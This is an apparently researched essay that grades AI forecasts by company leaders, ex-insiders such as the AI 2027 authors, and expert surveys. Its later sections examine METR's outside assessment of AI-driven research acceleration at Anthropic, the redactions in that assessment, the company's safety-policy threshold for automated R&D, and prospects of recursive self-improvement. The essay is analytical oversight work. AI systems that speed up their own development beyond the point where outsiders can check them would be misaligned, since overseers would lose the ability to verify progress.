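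Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" was bolder than that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Nobel-level models would take another two, three or "maybe four" years, which gives a window from March 2027 to March 2029. He put his confidence at 70 or 80%. The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems by early 2027, around the very start of Amodei's window. The two descriptions of the technology are similar, so a reader who took the company's date as Amodei's own would have thought him more confident in an early arrival than he was. Amodei's forecast is also easier to score because he gave a probability. Using the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score will be 0.06 if the models arrive by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't.

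Some leaders' predicted dates have kept moving later. In August 2023 Amodei said that in two or three years AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Critics took this as a forecast of general AI and complained that by early 2025 he was again saying two to three years. The complaint is only partly fair, because the 2023 forecast was about an hour's convincing conversation, which is much easier than Nobel-level work in many fields. Musk's change is harder to defend. He moved his deadline from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, after a decade of predicting almost every year that fully autonomous Teslas were about a year away.

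### Whose code, and which agents?

Amodei's best-known forecast was that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months. Whether it was accurate depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't say.

Fortune (2025) reported the remark as a forecast about all code, and as such it was badly wrong. One estimate made after the six months had passed put AI's share of new code at about 40%, and its share of the code that went into products at 20 to 25%. But Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. If his figures are right and the forecast covered only those companies, it came true about a month late.

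Amodei's forecast should count as a miss, because the industry-wide reading is the more natural one. He was answering a question about what AI would do to jobs in general, and the audience had no reason to think he meant only a few companies. There is some support for the narrower reading, since he introduced the forecast with the words "what we are finding", which suggests that he was thinking of Anthropic's experience.

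Even if Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code had come true, we could have concluded little from it about jobs. *2025 in AI predictions* grades it false "in the relevant sense" and argues that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and checking. An AI that writes 90% of the lines saves at most 30% of the week. Amodei made much the same point in his next few sentences, which the headlines mostly left out. He said programmers would still have to decide what the program should do, how it should fit with other people's code and whether the design was secure.

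Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more precise forecast in 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the coding agents that Meta was building for its own use, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. He thus specified whose code he meant and what counted as writing it, but outsiders would have to rely on Meta for the result.

Altman's forecast that agents may join the workforce is hard to grade, because a forecaster who says that something may happen is not wrong if it doesn't, and because it is unclear what joining the workforce means. By June 2025 Altman thought it had more or less happened, saying that agents could now effectively do the work of entry-level employees (Fortune, 2025). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, scores the forecast as missed.

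Other evidence is mixed. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, while general-purpose agents that book trips or fill in spreadsheets struggled to attract users. According to Todd, people used AI to help with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4%, but helping with 5.7% of tasks is still a long way from being a new kind of employee. Altman had also said that agents might "materially change the output of companies", which in 2025 was plausible only for some software companies.

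A grader can also score a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that within five years AI would do better than radiologists and that people should stop training as radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The advice was clearly bad, but the forecast was about how well AI would do the work, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure.

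### Does "six months" mean six to 18?

Todd thinks people could have corrected well for company leaders' optimism over the past 18 months by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would happen in six to 18 months.

This fits the near-term forecasts fairly well. By Amodei's account, AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code after seven months; he had forecast three to six. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year, which the critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". If Schmidt's is the July forecast that Todd praises, the Navier–Stokes result came about 14 months after it. That two-month delay looks small next to the error of the AI researchers who expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve such a problem.

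Amodei's 90% forecast for the whole industry is harder to assess. The eighteen months from March 2025 ended in September 2026, and it is difficult to measure how much of the world's code AI writes. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends again on whose code he meant.

The rule also fails in the other direction, since OpenAI's forecast about significant discoveries was too slow. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, was also too slow when he predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was already 12 hours at 50% success, though the longest published horizon at 80% success was still only about three hours in May. Schrittwieser based his forecast on METR's public trend, so it is a good forecast by an insider but not evidence of inside knowledge.

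Todd's correction from six months to 18 could mean that events take up to three times as long as leaders expect, or that they come up to a year late. The difference matters for longer forecasts. Amodei's window for Nobel-level AI closes in March 2029. Allowing for a delay of up to a year would extend it to March 2030, which is still a striking forecast. Allowing up to three times as long would extend it to March 2037, and Amodei would no longer disagree with many of his critics. Todd's 18 months of evidence can't show which reading is right, because no forecast made in that period could have come true three years late.

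Amodei's assessment suggests a delay somewhere in between. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". He added that he might not have predicted how far ahead of other skills coding would get. An error of a year or two is small over a decade, but many of the forecasts in the table covered only a year or two.

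Neither version of the correction would have made the founders' forecasts accurate. Tripling Simon's twenty years gives 2025, when AI still could not do all the work that a person can. The correction also does little to help judge Musk's 2024 forecast. That forecast looked about 21 months ahead, so tripling would give him until 2029, and a correction that generous could excuse almost any forecast.

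### Two scenarios, before and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one detailed scenario before working at an AI company and another afterwards. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, using public evidence, then joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024. The second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it.

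The first scenario got several important developments right more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted that models would reason in steps before answering and be given more computing power to do so. It also predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping restrictions on AI chip exports. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it also got many things wrong. For example, AI has been less effective at propaganda than Kokotajlo feared.

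Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 thought the scenario seemed about right, so its success is not quite a victory for an outsider. Much of what surprised the public was ordinary opinion among a small group of well-informed people. When asked how much of his success came from unusual skill, he replied that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things while nobody else does and then extrapolate simply. Someone who follows the field could do this without inside information.

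*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events move as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading AI company's value rises from $300 billion in early April 2025 to $500 billion in June, which takes between two and three months. OpenAI actually reached $500 billion in October, after six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives a multiplier of about 0.44.

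| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | – | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | – | 0.17 times the predicted pace |

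The time horizon has two multipliers because the group's original graph contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than the trajectory the group's model implied but only two-thirds as fast as the one on the published graph. The multiplier for AI's effect on research is low mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo later decided that they had overestimated this effect at the start. They now think the effect at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025.

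Overall, they estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. By then, company valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, and revenue had moved further ahead of it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would arrive in August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so in February they gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

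This calculation assumes that a multiplier measured in 2025 and 2026 also applies to the events of 2027. The first part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends, while the second depends on AI greatly accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo accepts that this is harder to predict than anything in his 2021 scenario. Good grades so far show that he and his colleagues can forecast benchmarks, revenue and data centres fairly well, but the most controversial part of the scenario has not yet been tested.

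Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work. They chose how to group and average the predictions, and had to estimate AI's effect on research, which nobody can observe directly. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the less flattering 58 to 66% as their headline figure and published a spreadsheet of all the predictions, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously.

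*AI 2027* does much worse in an outside comparison by Naam, who calculates that its task lengths, at 80% success, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of nearly seven doublings. Some of this gap must come from the difference between everyday work and tidy test problems, which Lifland and Kokotajlo's comparison avoids by using METR's own measurements. But Naam's comparison is still relevant to readers who want to know what AI can do in a real research team.

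Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, so it is also unfair to treat 2027 as the date the whole group expected. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think the event will probably happen later, for example by giving 2027 a 20% chance and spreading most of the rest over many later years, with a smaller chance for each. Lifland has said that he thought there was only about a one-in-five chance of progress as fast as in the scenario. Progress at 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore roughly what the group should have expected from its own forecasts, although the scenario's title encouraged people to remember the earlier date.

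Working at OpenAI did not obviously make Kokotajlo a better forecaster. His 2021 scenario was at least as impressive as his 2025 one, but the later scenario attempted something more difficult, had five authors and appeared when far more people were following AI. Comparing the two therefore can't isolate the effect of what he learned inside the company.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, a former insider, and his colleague Lifland, who has not worked at a leading AI company, used the same model to forecast when an AI would automate coding. Lifland is first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance that it would take until after April 2030. Lifland was much less certain, with a median of January 2030 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Kokotajlo's forecast had also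 changed quickly, from a median of 2029 in February. The outcome will show whose median was closer, but two people are too few to show whether inside experience made the difference.

### Insiders as a group

The best-known forecasts are a poor sample of what insiders think. AI Forecast Ledger, which says it records the loudest predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Three of these came from heads of AI companies, and it marked all three as missed. This is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because leaders who were right half the time would still miss three in a row one time in eight. All three forecasts were also about 2025, so a single disappointing year could have caused all the misses.

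Outsiders who make bold short-range forecasts do badly too. *2025 in AI predictions* graded 12 forecasts about 2025, by insiders and others, and found only one clearly correct, Marcus's forecast that AI would fail most of a set of difficult tasks. The post warns that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Company leaders may also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

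Former insiders have a more varied record. Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in 2024 and published *Situational Awareness*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, the same year. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that most of its predictions have held up. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual total was on course for $650 to 700 billion. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought in 2025 that AI would probably become capable of causing a very serious incident that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this likely false. Matthews also praises Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, neither of whom has worked at a leading AI company, for very accurate predictions about 2025.

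Insiders also disagree with each other. While Amodei was saying that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that companies would not reach it just by making language models bigger, as Fortune (2025) reported. Of the OpenAI co-founders who have left the company, Andrej Karpathy expects the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve, and Ilya Sutskever says AI will be able to learn as well as a person in five to 20 years. Kokotajlo, Karpathy and Sutskever all worked at OpenAI, though over different periods, and reached very different conclusions about how soon such AI would come.

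A survey can avoid relying on the most outspoken people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), industry professionals' forecasts did not differ systematically from those of computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. This is some evidence that the leaders are unusual even within their own industry. But many people in the AI industry have never used an unreleased model, and those who have could hold different views.

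## What do insiders know that the public trend does not show?

Someone who has seen an unreleased model's test scores can usually forecast the next release better than a published chart would allow. Staff at AI companies also have other private evidence, some of which reaches much further ahead:

| Private evidence | What it helps to forecast | Rough reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | The next release | Weeks to several months |
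| Results of small test runs | A model the company has not finished training | Several months to a year |
| Planned training compute | The size of the next few models | One to three years |
| How much AI speeds up the company's own research | The pace of progress itself | Possibly years, with large errors |

Employees who have used an unreleased model know what it can do before the public does, and the length of that lead depends on how long the company waits to release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so some of its staff had a lead of about seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a graph of the code its engineers produce, which marks separate dates for when staff got access to Mythos Preview and when it was released.

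A company has to order chips and arrange data centres long before it trains a model, so insiders know its plans for computing power well in advance. Outsiders can follow some of this through company accounts and construction sites, but they can't see how the company divides its computing power among training, experiments and serving customers.

Evidence about AI's effect on research is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. But speeding up code is only one part of research, so the company's research cannot have sped up 52 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years, but the company says this almost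 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Extrapolating from private data

Some insider forecasts need hardly any judgement. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, before it had finished training the model. As the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, researchers trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses:

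L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain however large C became. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as C grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was accurate.

Suppose b is −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power then removes 11% of the loss above c, and a 10,000-fold increase removes 37%. The calculation is easy, but only OpenAI had the small models needed to fit the curve. An employee who said in 2022 that the next model would be much better might have sounded like an expert trusting a hunch, even though a curve fitted to private data gave the same answer.

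A company cannot tell from a model's predicted loss what the model will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. Those predictions were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. Other skills were harder to forecast. On one reasoning test, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. So although OpenAI's staff could predict GPT-4's loss precisely, they still needed judgement to say how useful it would be.

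### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most information about what happens inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results.

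METR did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is *s*, the part due to AI is then roughly 1 + 0.8 × (*s* − 1), which gives the last column here:

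| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier rate | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | About 1.8; 1.2 or 2.6 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

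METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later increase. If the recent pace is the same in both calculations, the earlier pace would have to be about a third faster than in Anthropic's own figures (1.9 ÷ 1.4 = 1.36). The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

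A doubling is more impressive because METR's comparison period already includes at least part of an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI had already found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies released the first of these models during METR's comparison period.

### What the unreleased models added

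The scores of unreleased models gave METR evidence that no public chart contained. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that public models alone could support the argument that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A jump and a lasting acceleration can both explain one high score, but after a jump later models run parallel to the old trend line, whereas after a lasting acceleration they rise further and further above it. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier publications.

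But a faster rise on Anthropic's index need not mean equally fast progress on other measures. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd used the past relation between that index and METR's time horizons to estimate how Mythos Preview would do. He expected a horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success, which would be six months of progress in two months. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, about half his estimate. Time horizons are noisy, so this does not refute the index, but it shows how large an error an outsider can make even with a correct inside figure.

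The guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but other causes, such as hiring, remain possible. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025 and that AI had since become the main one. At the time of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without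 people, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasoned that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers much more than twofold.

An AI's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Researchers can improve the algorithms, but they can't make the supply of chips grow faster. If chips and algorithms had contributed equally to growth, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for the total pace to double (1 + 3 = 2 × 2). If algorithms had contributed twice as much as chips, algorithmic progress would have to be two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up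 and its cause.

Cotra then estimates that each researcher now works roughly ten times as fast as without AI. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. With the same compute, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

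Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12. This is weak confirmation, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the starting point. If AI alone makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, the same equations, before the adjustment for harder ideas, give 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour instead of roughly four to nine.

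### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

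Readers can examine the published benchmark analysis and see how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. They are much less able to check the 80% figure because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, among other things. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That finding may matter more for forecasts than the current pace does, and the public cannot check it either.

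Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing how to speed up their research. But it means that companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide the evidence that would be most useful to forecasters.

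Publishing the removed evidence would not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR about how to combine it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public about its speed-up with what it wrote privately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and gave METR a private version. Brinsa quotes the two versions' statements about how much AI was speeding up research:

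| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | – | The estimate is more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

The public version did express some uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models. But readers were unlikely to guess that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was so close to two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

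Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it was a poor forecast to give outsiders. Anthropic's estimate was just below two, with a real chance that the true value was above two, but it publicly said only "not yet". Outsiders could reasonably have taken that to mean 1.3 or 1.5. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is small compared with the uncertainty, so reporting only whether the estimate was above or below two left out most of what Anthropic knew.

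The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra explains that the company would meet it if capabilities advanced at twice their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation could plausibly explain the increase. In an early November filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

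In this case, the private evidence was slightly more dramatic than the public statements. Outsiders may expect the opposite, because company leaders have often predicted faster progress than occurred.

### What the disclosure did to outside forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed the forecasts it had published less than three months earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's previous model, which was the most aggressive version, the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. The group calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that the same quantity, AI's effect on research,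 was advancing at only 0.17 times the scenario's pace.

The update forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and his colleagues had expected it later. By November, every author thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Many things influenced them, but METR's report influenced them most.

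The group supported the change with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of its full model:

| Method | Resulting date | Main source of its figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |
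| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness for research per point on the capabilities index | December 2027 | Staff reports |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of software progress that feeds on itself | Sometime in 2027 | Mainly the assumption that the feedback is strong enough |
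| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Nearly all these dates fall within about 18 months of each other, but they are far from independent, because every method except Davidson's model relies on Anthropic's figures or on METR's interpretation of them. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or METR gave AI too much credit, several of the dates would move later. The staff reports are the figures most open to exaggeration, but extrapolating them directly gives the latest date in the table.

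Agreement between methods had misled Lifland and colleagues before. In August, they had used three methods to predict when AI would automate coding, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI helped programmers. The three dates were surprisingly similar, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. Within three months, METR's estimate was in a range that was very unlikely under the resulting model.

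The earliest date, February 2027, also needs the most caution. To get it, the group ran its model many times and discarded simulations that did not match METR's estimate of a 1.7 speed-up in November. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached 1.7, so nearly all of his were too slow. The few that remained had unusual settings, and the group was using them to forecast further ahead with a model that had just missed METR's estimate by a wide margin. When the group also required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that match only the November figure.

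### Did outsiders learn something new?

Much of what Anthropic's staff believed was already public. In an April 2026 survey, they estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, but said that believing in one would radically shorten the author's timelines. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz had already taken such statements seriously, so he changed his forecasts only slightly after METR's report. He asks why others had not expected people with inside information to mean what they said.

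The August forecasts show how much outsiders had discounted the insiders' figures. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation started from AI doubling the speed of coding, and assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus one) would double every five months. He counted coding as automated once the speed-up reached 20-fold. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain had been doubling about every two months. With that rate and a starting speed-up of 4, the same formula gives January 2027. Kokotajlo thought that staff probably overestimated the speed-up and that Mythos had been above the trend. He also partly deferred to other researchers he respected, whose impression was that the gain was doubling more slowly.

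Those were reasonable grounds for caution, and METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence. Then in November, people who did not work for Anthropic, and who according to Mowshowitz had not expected much acceleration, looked at the private data and largely agreed with the company. That is better evidence than another staff survey. But outsiders still could not see most of what had persuaded METR, so they were partly trusting METR instead of Anthropic.

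The size of the change in forecasts is harder to justify from the report alone. If METR was five times as likely to publish these findings with a real AI speed-up of 1.7 as without one, a 4% probability (odds of 1 to 24) would rise only to 17%. Reaching 50% would take findings 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it. A forecaster who had started from 15%, to allow for the model being wrong, would reach 47% with the same five-to-one evidence. The August model was probably too confident, which made the November report look more surprising than it should have.

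How surprising the report was also depends on which estimate people use. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The benchmark index implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 for Anthropic alone, far above that range, but about 1.3, the top of the range, when it includes all developers' models.

Anthropic's staff therefore seem to have had real information about the current pace of their research, though how much is uncertain. A date in 2027 also depends on how fast AI learns to choose good research questions, and on how much better it has to become before a company no longer needs its human researchers. Anthropic may have private evidence about how fast AI is learning to choose questions, but neither its staff nor anyone else has past cases that show how much better it has to become.

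## Can experts' and insiders' reports be taken at face value?

Even people with good evidence can report it badly. The wording of a question can shift their forecasts by decades, and people often misjudge how much AI is helping them. Some also work for companies that benefit if outsiders overestimate or underestimate progress.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random,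 so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this 69-year gap to show how much wording matters. Connacher Murphy of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two milestones are the same. Perhaps a machine could do each of a manager's tasks separately but fail to combine them, though combining them is arguably another task.

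The medians make the disagreement look larger than it was. The researchers' dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, only ten years apart. Many forecasters think the probability rises slowly in the distant future, so a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in the median year. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance by 2050 and adds a quarter of a percentage point for each later year, which puts their median at 2070. A colleague who is five points more confident throughout has a median of 2050.

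Surveys can also ask about the same milestone by fixing the probability and asking for a year ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), or by fixing the year and asking for a probability ("How likely is it by 2050?"). Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit a single probability distribution. AI Impacts has used both versions, and people asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates. One possible reason is that naming a year encourages people to imagine the event happening, while someone asked for a probability can easily say 5%. Asking only "When will it happen?" is worse than either version, because some people will give their median and others the single most likely year.

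Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format of the question. Bouchard describes a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. Murphy thinks this is a particular problem with low probabilities. That seems right, since 1% can feel like the smallest sensible percentage, and the examples pulled the other group towards tiny numbers. I expect the effect would be much smaller for a forecast near 50%.

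### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake by reporting its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers to one question as answers to another.

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solved difficult problems in new ways. In the rapid one, it outcompeted any human software engineer and wrote novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the institute reported the latter as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

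Two panellists could both answer 23% while expecting different things. One is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so he sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The second panellist might also answer 0%, which is the most likely share. Bouchard compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

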